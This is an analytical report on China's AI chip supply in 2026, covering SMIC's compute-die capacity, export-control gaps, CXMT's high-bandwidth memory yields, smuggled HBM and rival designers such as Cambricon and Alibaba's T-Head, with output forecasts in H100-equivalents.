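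As of February 2026, SMIC was still the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Two Huawei-linked companies, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, were building pilot and development lines, some for processes more advanced than 10 nm. A pilot line is used to get a process working and makes few chips for sale. Tom's Hardware also reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated plants that could eventually exceed SMIC's current output on comparable lines, but their ownership does not seem to be publicly known. Their output of Ascend dies is also unknown, and it is safest to assume it is close to zero for 2026.

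So far these plants may have helped Ascend more as a source of equipment. According to CSIS, SMIC obtained American tools from Huawei's Dongguan factory and two other chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, in a deal negotiated in late 2024 and completed in early 2025. SiEn and Pensun had bought the tools legally, after telling the suppliers that they had no affiliation with Huawei and would use the tools only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. They had too few customers to use all the tools, some of which had never run. CSIS expected the transfer to end SMIC's tool shortage in the near term and leave floor space as the next limit. Zhao's remarks a year later suggest that SMIC was short of tools again.

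### Equipment controls

The transfer worked because of a gap in the export controls. The United States bans some tools for all of China but restricts others only for certain factories or uses. A seller can supply a restricted tool to a factory that promises to make older chips, but has little control over the tool afterwards. Moving it to SMIC's 7 nm plant would require a new American licence, but CSIS points out that SMIC is already breaking US rules by making 7 nm chips on American equipment.

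Delays also weaken the equipment controls. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its rules and expects their governments to adopt similar ones. Patel and colleagues write that those governments often act six months later, or never, and that Chinese factories order years' worth of machines in the meantime. Japan and the Netherlands also had no matching rules on re-exports, so a restricted tool could reach China through another country.

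Country-wide bans on the etching, coating, inspection and measurement tools that SMIC lacks would probably do the most to slow it within the next two years. A ban on new lithography machines would take longer to have an effect because SMIC already owns many. It would matter more if China tried to reach 100,000 wafers a month, especially on N+4, where each wafer needs more patterning. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) calls lithography one of the hard bottlenecks for China because Chinese chipmakers have lost all access to extreme-ultraviolet machines and much of their access to advanced deep-ultraviolet ones. Chinese engineers have reportedly built partial prototypes of an extreme-ultraviolet machine, but these are unlikely to be reliable enough for a factory.

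Controls on components could slow SiCarrier and other Chinese toolmakers. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed such controls. Patel and colleagues welcomed the proposal but doubted it would be enough, because suppliers in countries without them, such as Switzerland's VAT Group, could keep selling. Rules that name individual factories are also becoming less effective as SMIC's processes spread to Hua Hong.

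### Do compute dies still limit Ascend output?

Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that SMIC's factories no longer limited Ascend production and that memory had become the limit. The figures for 2026 mostly support this. Epoch AI's median estimate includes 1.07 million chips of the 950 series. If 20% fail in packaging, Huawei needs about 2.7 million good dies, which SMIC could make from 4,400 wafers a month at a 35% yield. The estimate also includes 430,000 910Cs. Even if none of these used leftover TSMC dies, they would take another 6,300 wafers a month at an 18% yield. The total of 10,700 wafers a month is about half of SMIC's capacity in the low case and less than a quarter of SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000.

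In the low case, however, the 30 million phone processors would bring the total to 18,500 wafers a month. That is almost all of SMIC's capacity, before it makes anything for Huawei's servers or for another AI chip designer. So if Nikkei's figure is right, compute dies and memory could both be scarce, and Huawei would get its dies by crowding out SMIC's other customers.

China's negotiating position also suggests that memory was scarcer. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington in 2025 to loosen the controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. This is not conclusive, because governments tend to ask for what they think they can get.

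The best evidence on the other side comes from the 950PR. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 in 2026, and Tom's Hardware expected this to fall short of demand. Prices reportedly rose by about 20% after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4, a model optimised for Ascend, in April. The 950PR probably contains no HBM, in which case an HBM shortage cannot directly explain why Huawei didn't make more. The limit may have been compute dies, though it could also have been packaging or the chip's own type of memory. The long production cycle could also explain the shortfall by itself, because a wafer that SMIC started in response to the April orders would not become a finished chip until December.

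The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) notes that the 950 has less processing power than the 910C by the measure used in US export controls, and takes this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make Ascend dies at scale. It also raises the possibility that TSMC had made nearly all the dies in the 910 series. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. At an 18% yield, that would have taken nearly 15,000 wafers a month, most of the capacity that CSIS reported at the start of that year. Both positions look too strong. Huawei's choice of a smaller die does suggest that good dies were scarce when it designed the 950, but the smaller die also makes them much less scarce now.

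If memory were plentiful, SMIC's wafer output could limit production instead. With 20% packaging losses, the five million 910Cs that Patel and colleagues thought possible in 2026 would take 73,000 wafers a month at an 18% yield, or 33,000 at 40%. Their forecast therefore depends on SMIC having the high capacity they estimate and achieving the better yield. Five million 950s would take fewer wafers, about 21,000 a month at a 35% yield, but still more than SMIC's entire capacity in the low case.

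Later Ascends will probably not need fewer wafers for the same computing power. Epoch AI expects the 960 to be twice as fast as the 950 on the same N+3 process, so Huawei will have to use larger dies or more of them. This makes 950-size dies a fair guide to the silicon needed through 2028. Epoch AI forecasts that Chinese HBM alone will support about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, which would take about 8,000 wafers a month at a 35% yield. SMIC could probably manage that even in the low case. Epoch AI also considers an extreme scenario in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories that year, and makes 11 million H100-equivalents. Those would take about 90,000 wafers a month, which is more than SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have for all its customers in 2027. With the lower defect density, they would take about 55,000.

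## Chinese high-bandwidth memory: CXMT, XMC and the tightest constraint

SMIC can probably make enough compute dies for every Ascend that Huawei can equip with HBM. Once the Korean HBM stacks run out, the number of Ascends will depend mainly on how much HBM CXMT can make. CXMT makes huge volumes of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, but it had barely started on HBM by late 2026. In November, Stan (2026) reported in *HBM smuggling* that Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM. That request only makes sense if Huawei has more compute dies than it has memory for, so it is good evidence that memory is the scarcer part.

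### How a DRAM maker builds a stack

A memory factory makes HBM dies much as it makes other DRAM. It then etches deep vertical holes in the dies and fills them with copper, so that power and data can pass between the dies once they are stacked. The factory grinds the wafer down to a few tens of microns and cuts it into individual dies. It or a packaging firm then stacks these, usually eight or twelve high, on a base die that connects them to the processor.

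HBM yield depends on how many dies pass testing and how many of the stacks built from them work. An HBM die is larger than an ordinary DRAM die and has to perform better, so fewer pass the first test. Thinned dies can then crack or warp, and some bonds don't hold. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies pass and that 70% of its 8-high stacks work, for an overall yield of about 25%. At an illustrative die size of 120 mm², a wafer has room for about 530 dies. At these yields, 185 of them pass, which is enough for 23 stacks, of which 16 work.

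Taller stacks are harder to make. If every layer is equally likely to ruin the stack, a 70% yield over eight layers means each layer succeeds 95.6% of the time. At that rate, a 12-layer stack would yield 58%, and overall yield would fall to 20%. Wang and colleagues report that even leading memory makers struggle with cracked dies and heat in 12-high stacks.

### Why CXMT has converted so little

CXMT has plenty of DRAM capacity that it could convert to HBM. Wang and colleagues put its total capacity at about 265,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025, with only 5,000 (2%) used for HBM. They expect the total to reach 350,000 at the end of 2026 and 500,000 at the end of 2028. Over the same period, they expect HBM capacity to grow to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 (20% of the total) at the end of 2028. If CXMT used half of its 2026 capacity for HBM, it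 could make some 34 million stacks a year even at a 25% yield.

Equipment is one obstacle. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT had not yet built the tooling to convert its lines. They considered the conversion inevitable but thought well-designed sanctions could slow it a great deal. CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and it could still buy leading equipment for the vertical wiring from Japanese suppliers. The newest bonding machines are under export controls, but older ones do the same job more slowly. Chinese toolmakers, including Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason, are developing machines to assemble the stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

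The profitability of ordinary memory is probably the bigger obstacle for now. A worldwide DRAM shortage lifted CXMT's operating margin to about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, when nearly all of its sales were ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a comparable wafer of HBM, so CXMT would have to charge more than three times as much per gigabyte for HBM to earn the same revenue per wafer. CXMT's listing prospectus allocates 29.5 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) to production lines and research without mentioning HBM. The forecast of 100,000 wafers a month allows for government pressure on CXMT to convert more capacity to HBM than it otherwise would.

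Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relays a claim by the Korean outlet ET News that CXMT is moving about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM. That would be 50,000 to 70,000 wafers a month, about twice the estimate for the end of 2026. The shift has not yet shown up in CXMT's sales. In August 2026 TrendForce reported that LPDDR brought in 66% of the company's main revenue and DDR, the standard memory for computers, another 32%, which leaves under 3% for HBM and everything else.

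### CXMT and XMC in late 2026

The recent generations of HBM, each faster than the one before, are HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. SK hynix, the Korean market leader, began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, and by 2026 it and Samsung had moved on to HBM4, according to The Investor.

Digitimes reported that CXMT sent HBM3 samples to Huawei in 2025 and planned large-scale production for 2026, but CXMT fell behind. In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* attributed the delay to technical barriers and official pressure to use Chinese suppliers. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites Korean reporting that CXMT was still testing its HBM3 and had only enough supplies for a sample run. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to make 8-high HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E, because customers would want something more competitive by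 2027.

CXMT seems to have moved to HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported at the end of August that CXMT was making it in small quantities. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) said the company would go into production even though as few as 20% of its chips were usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, puts the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, and says limited production was due to begin within two months. In tests, the new memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. The yield is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues had assumed for HBM3, which is easier to make, so on yield CXMT is doing slightly better than they expected.

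Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon have tested CXMT's HBM3E, according to The Investor. Huawei is likely to be a large customer too, but Wang and colleagues think Chinese chip designers would all still choose foreign HBM if they could get it.

Outsiders know less about XMC. Tom's Hardware expected XMC and its affiliate YMTC, a flash memory maker, to produce HBM3 in volume in 2026 or 2027. YMTC has experience bonding wafers and plans to concentrate on assembly, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. Another company, JHICC, makes the older HBM2E on a small scale, mostly for testing and niche uses.

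No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it, so the memory in the first 950DTs could be from CXMT, XMC or a foreign supplier.

Huawei is also designing its own HBM. It will present the design in February 2027 at ISSCC, a leading chip-design conference, where CXMT will also present research, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). The design has twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) reports that it has 4,096 data connections, double the HBM4 standard.

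A wide interface lets a memory maker reach high bandwidth with slow circuits. Each of the 950DT's four stacks delivers 1 TB/s. With 4,096 connections, each has to carry only about 2 gigabits per second, compared with nearly 8 for the 1,024 connections of ordinary HBM3E. A wide interface therefore suits a company whose DRAM is a few years behind, and Wang and colleagues expect custom designs to close the gap in bandwidth.

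Huawei's design joins five layers by bonding whole wafers together, so the manufacturer cannot discard bad dies before stacking them, and one bad die in any layer can spoil the stack. If 35% of dies worked, fewer than 1% of five-layer stacks would have no bad die. If 90% worked, the share would be 59%. Spare circuits could rescue some stacks with bad dies, but CXMT would probably need much better die yields before it could make such a design in volume.

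### From wafer starts to Ascends

To convert CXMT's wafer starts into a number of Ascends, Epoch AI begins with the 30,000 HBM wafers a month that Wang and colleagues expect for 2026. It assumes CXMT reaches that rate only in December, and it applies its usual five-month production lag. This gives a 2026 output of about 90,000 wafers, a quarter of the 360,000 that a full year at that rate would produce.

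At 16 working stacks per wafer, CXMT would make about 1.4 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 75% of CXMT's output goes to Huawei, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Huawei would then have 1.2 million stacks, enough for about 300,000 950DTs at four stacks each. If packaging ruined 20% of them, 245,000 would work. Epoch AI's own median estimate is about 240,000, all 96 GB versions, which probably have 8-high stacks instead of the 12-high stacks of the 144 GB version.

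The 2025 forecast by Patel and colleagues of two million domestic stacks implies 32 million GB of memory if the stacks are the 16 GB kind used in the 910C. That is close to the 29 million GB in 1.2 million of the 950DT's 24 GB stacks. But two million 16 GB stacks can equip 250,000 910Cs, or 190,000 H100-equivalents, while 1.2 million 24 GB stacks can equip 240,000 950DTs, or only 120,000 H100-equivalents.

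Epoch AI lowers Huawei's share of CXMT's output to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, because other Chinese chip designers will compete for that output. Its median estimate for 2028 is just under a million H100-equivalents. The same inputs give a figure for 2027 if CXMT adds capacity evenly within each year.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafer starts a month, at year-end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
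| CXMT wafers in that year's finished chips | 90,000 | 385,000 | 725,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's output | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | 120,000 | 340,000 to 680,000 | just under 1 million |

The low end for 2027 assumes that CXMT's overall yield stays at 25% and that Huawei sells the 144 GB version of the 950DT, which needs 50% more memory than the 96 GB version for the same arithmetic speed. The high end assumes that the yield rises to a third and that Huawei sells the 96 GB version. Half a million is a reasonable central figure.

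Epoch AI's confidence intervals are wide. Its median estimates have Nvidia producing about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028, and it says the ratio stays above 20 even at the extremes. If Nvidia's output matches the median, that would still allow Huawei to produce up to about five million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also says its results are upper bounds if packaging or compute dies turn out to be scarcer than memory.

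### A late start and low yields

The 2026 estimate already looks too high. To meet it, CXMT would have had to start nearly all of the 90,000 wafers by July, a month before The Information reported the company's first small quantities of HBM3E. CXMT could have made that much HBM3 instead, but this would be hard to reconcile with Downing's account. Brokers whose research CFi.CN summarises expect Huawei to supply the 950DT in volume only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and they attribute this timing to production capacity rather than weak demand. Many of the 240,000 chips will therefore probably come out in 2027.

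A delay in CXMT's ramp would remove a smaller share of the wafer supply in 2028 than in 2027. If the whole ramp runs six months late, the wafers available for 2027's chips fall from 385,000 to about 235,000, a loss of nearly 40%. For 2028's chips, they fall from 725,000 to about 535,000, a loss of about a quarter.

Yield matters more for 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chip that year to be the Ascend 960, which has about one H100-equivalent of compute and 288 GB of memory. By the same arithmetic, making nearly a million of them would require an overall HBM yield of about 40%. That is well below SK hynix's 70%, so CXMT could plausibly reach it in two years. But if CXMT stayed at 25%, Huawei would make only about 600,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, or 440,000 if there were also a six-month delay.

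Huawei's share of CXMT's output is largely a guess, but an error in it would change the supply estimate less. If Huawei received half of that output in 2028 instead of 65%, its memory supply would fall by a fifth.

### How much smuggled memory could add

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM will supply 80,000 950DTs in 2026. It assumes that two distributors earned all their revenue above normal levels by selling smuggled memory at $15 per GB, and that 80% of this memory went to Huawei. The estimate implies about $180 million of smuggled memory in total. It is speculative and could be too high or too low. HBM can cost several times its usual price through unofficial channels, according to Popa, and at $30 per GB the same revenue would cover memory for only 40,000 chips. But the estimate also leaves out any memory smuggled through other sellers.

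In Epoch AI's extreme case for 2028, Huawei would have ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM but would still make only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per GB, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Roughly $4 billion of smuggled HBM would double the computing power Huawei could make from Chinese memory alone that year.

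The 13 million stacks stockpiled before the controls held about 208 million GB, roughly three quarters of the domestic memory Huawei would have in 2028 on these figures. Another purchase of that size would less than double Huawei's output in 2028, whereas in 2026 it would have equaled several years of Chinese production.

### The 950PR's cheaper memory

The LPDDR-like memory in the 950PR lets Huawei avoid the HBM shortage. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could supply it, perhaps in a custom version for Huawei. LPDDR has none of the losses from stacking, and ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM. The wafers needed for the memory in 240,000 950DTs could therefore supply more than half a million 950PRs with 128 GB each.

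But the chip has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth. This matters little in prefill, when the chip processes all of the prompt's tokens together and so does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. It matters more in decoding, when the model generates the answer one token at a time, because the chip must read the model's parameters again for each one.

Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no other chip with this kind of memory, but Epoch AI notes that a severe enough shortage could lead Huawei to change them. The shortage is already raising chip prices. Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised theirs by 20% to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose, according to Popa.

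### Does training need HBM?

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, like Huawei, treats the 950DT, not the 950PR, as the training chip. If that is right, the 750,000 950PRs planned for 2026 add nothing to China's training capacity. But some parts of training benefit much more from extra bandwidth than others.

A rough calculation shows why. In FP8 each parameter takes up one byte, and the chip performs about two operations on it for every token, so processing *N* tokens together takes about 2*N* operations per byte of parameters read. The 950PR can do 10¹⁵ operations and read 1.6 × 10¹² bytes per second, or 625 operations per byte. It needs to process at least 313 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. The 950DT needs only 125 because its memory is faster.

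Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, passes this test easily. The developer has all the text in advance, so each chip can process thousands of tokens at once, much as in prefill. The H100 can perform about 600 FP8 operations for each byte it reads from memory, almost the same ratio as the 950PR, and developers have pretrained many leading models on it. By this measure, the 950DT has unusually high bandwidth for its speed.

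The calculation makes the 950PR look better than it is, because it counts only the reading of parameters. During training, a chip also stores intermediate results, reads them back, and updates the parameters after each batch. These steps involve little arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits their speed. Huawei recommends the 950DT for training, which carries some weight because the company knows its chips best, although it also has a commercial reason to keep the two products apart.

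Reinforcement learning makes HBM much more valuable. In this later stage of training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Writing the attempts is decoding, and the 950PR would have to write more than 300 at once to use its full speed. Even that might not be enough, because the chip also keeps a separate record of the earlier tokens for each attempt, called the KV cache, and rereads it at every step. Larger batches do not reduce the amount of cache read per attempt, which grows as the attempts get longer.

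Patel and colleagues argue that LPDDR and similar memory do not suit leading language models trained with modern reinforcement learning, or large-scale services for users. Reinforcement learning and serving both depend heavily on decoding, so the argument is much stronger for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. A developer could also pretrain on 950PRs and use 950DTs or 910Cs to generate the attempts for reinforcement learning.

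The estimate for 2026 depends heavily on how the 950PR is counted. The planned 750,000 950PRs are worth about 380,000 H100-equivalents, three times as much as 240,000 950DTs. For a run that is mostly pretraining, it seems reasonable to count the 950PRs at less than their full H100-equivalent value. For a run with a lot of reinforcement learning, the supply of chips with HBM is a better guide.

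## Cambricon, Alibaba and the other Chinese chip designers

Huawei's Chinese rivals ship about as many AI chips as Huawei does, but their chips are much slower. The market research firm IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Huawei's 812,000 were 49% of them. (Patel and colleagues' estimate of Huawei's output that year, 805,000, is almost the same.)

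Huawei accounts for about 77% of the computing power in the chips that Chinese designers have sold so far. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that 1.25 million Ascends provide as much computing power as about 700,000 H100s, and that 1.2 million chips from nine other companies provide as much as 204,000. Some of the smaller companies' figures date from mid-2025, so their total is probably a little low.

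The table combines IDC's shipments with ChinaTalk's conversion rates. ChinaTalk's rate for the 910B is 0.34 H100-equivalents, below the 0.38 used so far. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's market shares, and Eastmoney's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026) gives some of the unit counts. Figures marked "about" are calculated from market shares.

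| Designer | Units, 2025 | Units, first half of 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Compute dies made by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 | 0.34 to 0.77 | SMIC, earlier TSMC |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 133,000 | 0.15, or 0.61 for the newest | SMIC |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 | 0.26 | SMIC |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 | 0.13 | SMIC |
| Hygon | about 80,000 | about 60,000 | 0.17 | unclear |
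| Moore Threads | unclear | 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.15 | SMIC |
| MetaX | about 65,000 | unclear | 0.24 | SMIC |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | unclear | 0.18 | unclear |

Enflame and Biren are smaller still. ChinaTalk credits them with 80,000 and 12,000 chips in total, at about 0.19 H100-equivalents each.

Huawei made a little over half of the chips that the six largest Chinese suppliers shipped in the first half of 2026. If its chips averaged 0.5 H100-equivalents, it supplied about 80% of the six suppliers' combined computing power, or about two thirds if every T-Head chip was the newest model. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) also forecasts that Huawei will account for more than 50% of Chinese shipments for the year. The broker Bernstein gives Huawei about half of the whole Chinese market in 2026, including foreign chips, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI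 chip sales in China stall* (2026). IDC's figure for the first half is much lower, at 28%, mainly because Nvidia sold much more than Bernstein expected.

### Cambricon's target

Beijing-based Cambricon reportedly aimed to ship 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than four times the number IDC counted for 2025. Up to 300,000 would be its best chips, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that customers use these chips for both training and inference (running a finished model), and that ByteDance placed more than half of the orders.

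Cambricon will probably miss the target by more than half. It shipped about 100,000 chips in the first half of the year on revenue of 5.99 billion yuan, or about 60,000 yuan per chip. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at 3.53 billion yuan, which would be 59,000 chips at the same price. A similar fourth quarter would bring the year's total to about 220,000 chips, equivalent to 57,000 H100s. Weak demand does not seem to be the cause of the shortfall. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026) attributes Cambricon's slower second quarter to supply constraints as well as domestic competition.

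Cambricon's chips have improved slowly. TrendForce estimates that the SMIC-made 590 is only 15 to 20% faster than the TSMC-made Siyuan 290, which Cambricon launched in 2021. The 690 was still in testing in December 2025, and Cambricon was still quoting customers indicative prices for it in September 2026.

### Alibaba's Zhenwu chips

Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is the largest Chinese supplier after Huawei. Most of its chips so far are probably the Zhenwu 810E, which has 96 GB of HBM2E. Caixin Global (2026) places its hardware between the A800 and the H20, two chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules, and describes it as a processor designed for inference. But Alibaba also uses it for training. According to TechNode (2026), Alibaba runs the 810E in clusters of 10,000 and has optimised it for training and serving its Qwen models.

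The M890, announced in May 2026, is a much stronger chip. Peddie, in *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative*, gives it 0.6 PFLOPS in FP16 and 144 GB of HBM3, so it counts as 0.61 H100-equivalents, more than an Ascend 950. The number of M890s Alibaba has made is therefore the largest uncertainty in the table. Wccftech reports that T-Head had shipped about 560,000 Zhenwu chips by May, but that figure covers every model. T-Head's total output has also stopped growing, with 133,000 chips in the first half of 2026, no more than its average for six months of 2025.

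Alibaba plans to release the next model, the V900, in the first quarter of 2027. ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026) reports that the chip has 216 GB of memory and three times the performance of the M890. The performance claim more likely refers to a lower-precision format such as FP4, which the V900 supports, than to 16-bit arithmetic. If it referred to 16-bit arithmetic, the V900 would equal 1.8 H100s and, at the density of the Ascend 950, would need nearly 3,000 mm² of compute dies, more than three and a half times as much as the 950.

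The release date is also tight. In August, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said he expected a second-generation T-Head chip to tape out (go to the factory as a finished design) and enter production in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). If that chip is the V900 and SMIC takes eight months to make it, as JP Morgan estimates for an Ascend, few V900s will be ready before the second quarter of 2027.

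### Added supply or divided supply

These companies add to China's total supply of AI chips only if they use parts that Huawei could not have used. Otherwise, a Cambricon chip takes the place of an Ascend, and if a forecast already gives Huawei all the wafers and memory, adding Cambricon's target counts the same parts twice.

Nearly all of these designers depend on the same factories as Huawei for compute dies. TrendForce writes that Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, T-Head and Kunlunxin all use SMIC's N+2 process for their high-end products. It does not list Hygon, Enflame or Iluvatar, but they have few alternatives until Hua Hong's new lines add supply in late 2027.

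Whether sharing SMIC's capacity reduces Huawei's output depends on how many wafers SMIC starts. TrendForce considers that capacity the main obstacle to Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips, whereas Patel and colleagues think memory is scarcer. Tom's Hardware reports a yield of about 20% for Cambricon's largest dies. If each chip has one die as large as the 910C's, a wafer provides 16 good dies, and Cambricon would need about 3,300 wafers a month after packaging losses. In the low case, SMIC starts 20,000 wafers a month and Huawei's Ascend and phone chips leave only about 1,500, so Cambricon could reach its target only by taking wafers from Huawei. If SMIC starts 45,000, Cambricon would need 7% of them, and both companies could get enough.

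Foreign factories are mostly closed to all of these designers. The US Commerce Department's November 2024 order to TSMC covers AI accelerators. TSMC reportedly makes Alibaba's 5 nm XuanTie C950, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba Unveils RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU for AI Agents* (2026), but that chip is a CPU, a general-purpose processor. Iluvatar lost its packaging service in the month of the order and did not resume packaging until after February 2025, with a different supplier, Caixin Global (2025) reports. The timing suggests that the order caused the interruption.

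The other designers' clearest independent supply has been of older memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million HBM stacks that China imported before the controls, which leaves 2.6 million for everyone else. T-Head alone seems to have used more than that. An 810E needs six 16 GB stacks, so 560,000 chips would take about 3.4 million, even if no packages failed. If those stacks came out of the 13 million, Huawei got at most 74%, and it entered 2026 with enough memory for about 200,000 more 910Cs rather than 280,000. But Alibaba may have bought memory that the 13 million does not include, in which case its chips added to the national total without using memory that would have gone to Huawei. The same could be true of the M890, whose memory is probably also foreign because no Chinese company was making HBM3 in volume when Alibaba announced the chip.

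Alibaba's supply from that source will run out, as Huawei's will, and all of these companies will then depend on CXMT. They already seem to compete for the same memory. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar raised prices in September, as did Huawei, and attributes the increases to the cost of HBM. The price of Huawei's 950DT rose to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000).

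Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei leaves 35% of CXMT's output to other designers in 2028. If they got as much computing power from each memory stack as Huawei does, they would make about 450,000 H100-equivalents that year, bringing the national total to about 1.4 million. Huawei would reach the same total if it got all the memory.

Dividing the HBM supply among chip designers could reduce total computing power. The 96 GB version of the 950DT uses about 190 GB of HBM per H100-equivalent and the M890 about 240 GB, but the 810E uses 640 GB. An HBM stack in an 810E therefore supports less than a third as much arithmetic as one in a 950DT. Less of that memory is wasted if Alibaba uses the 810E for inference, where memory often matters more than arithmetic.

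### Training on several makes of chip

A developer cannot easily combine Huawei's Ascend, Cambricon's Siyuan and T-Head's Zhenwu chips in one training run. Each chip processes its part of a batch and must then exchange results with the others before the next step, so the fastest chips wait for the slowest. Chips of the same make exchange results over a fast private network. Cambricon's network is called MLU-Link and T-Head's is called ICN, and neither connects to Huawei's, so mixed chips would have to communicate over slower general-purpose links. Engineers would also have to write and tune the model's code separately for each company's software. T-Head has made its software open-source (Wang, 2026, *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service*), which makes it easier to adapt programs to its chips but does not solve the network problem.

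The largest training run therefore depends on the largest cluster of one make of chip that a single developer can use. For the smaller makes, these clusters have been modest. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 810Es would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. According to EnkiAI's *China’s Top 10 AI Chip Companies Leading the Self-Sufficiency Surge in 2025*, Baidu built a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800s for its ERNIE model, which would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP under the same assumptions. A cluster of just 10,000 Ascend 950DTs would perform more than Baidu's.

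Alibaba has the best chance of doing much better, because it designs the chips, owns the data centres and trains the models. In March 2026, TrendForce cited a report that outside customers used more than 60% of T-Head's chips. That leaves Alibaba at most 220,000 of the 560,000 shipped by May. If these were all 810Es and Alibaba used them only for one training run, they could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. This equals the run in the earlier example, where one developer had a tenth of the planned 2025 Ascend supply. But the chips are presumably spread over many sites, and many of them are needed to serve Qwen's users.

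Wu says that one cluster of V900s can hold up to 500,000 chips. T-Head would need almost two years to make that many at its present rate. The chips would need 108 million GB of HBM, or 135 million GB with packaging losses. The larger figure is about 90% of all the HBM that CXMT would make in 2027 if its overall yield stayed at 25%. Without a large foreign supply, Alibaba will not fill such a cluster that year.

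The smaller makers can still help the largest training run indirectly, by supplying chips for inference. Inference does not require thousands of chips to work in step, so a company can serve some users on Cambricon chips and others on Ascends. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chips are catching up in inference, while the government has had to roll back demands that companies use them for training. If ByteDance moves its chatbots to Cambricon chips, it can use the Ascends and Nvidia chips that had been running them for training. But when Cambricon uses HBM that Huawei would otherwise have bought, Huawei makes fewer Ascends. At Epoch AI's 2028 shares, Huawei makes about a third fewer than it would with all of China's HBM.

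## Forecasts of Chinese accelerator output compared

Forecasts of Ascend output based on Huawei's dies, memory and packaging range from 200,000 to 805,000 Ascends for 2025, and from 250,000 to two million for 2026. Some of the spread comes from disagreement, mostly about memory, and some from forecasters counting different things. The two million estimate was also set high on purpose.

### Who published what

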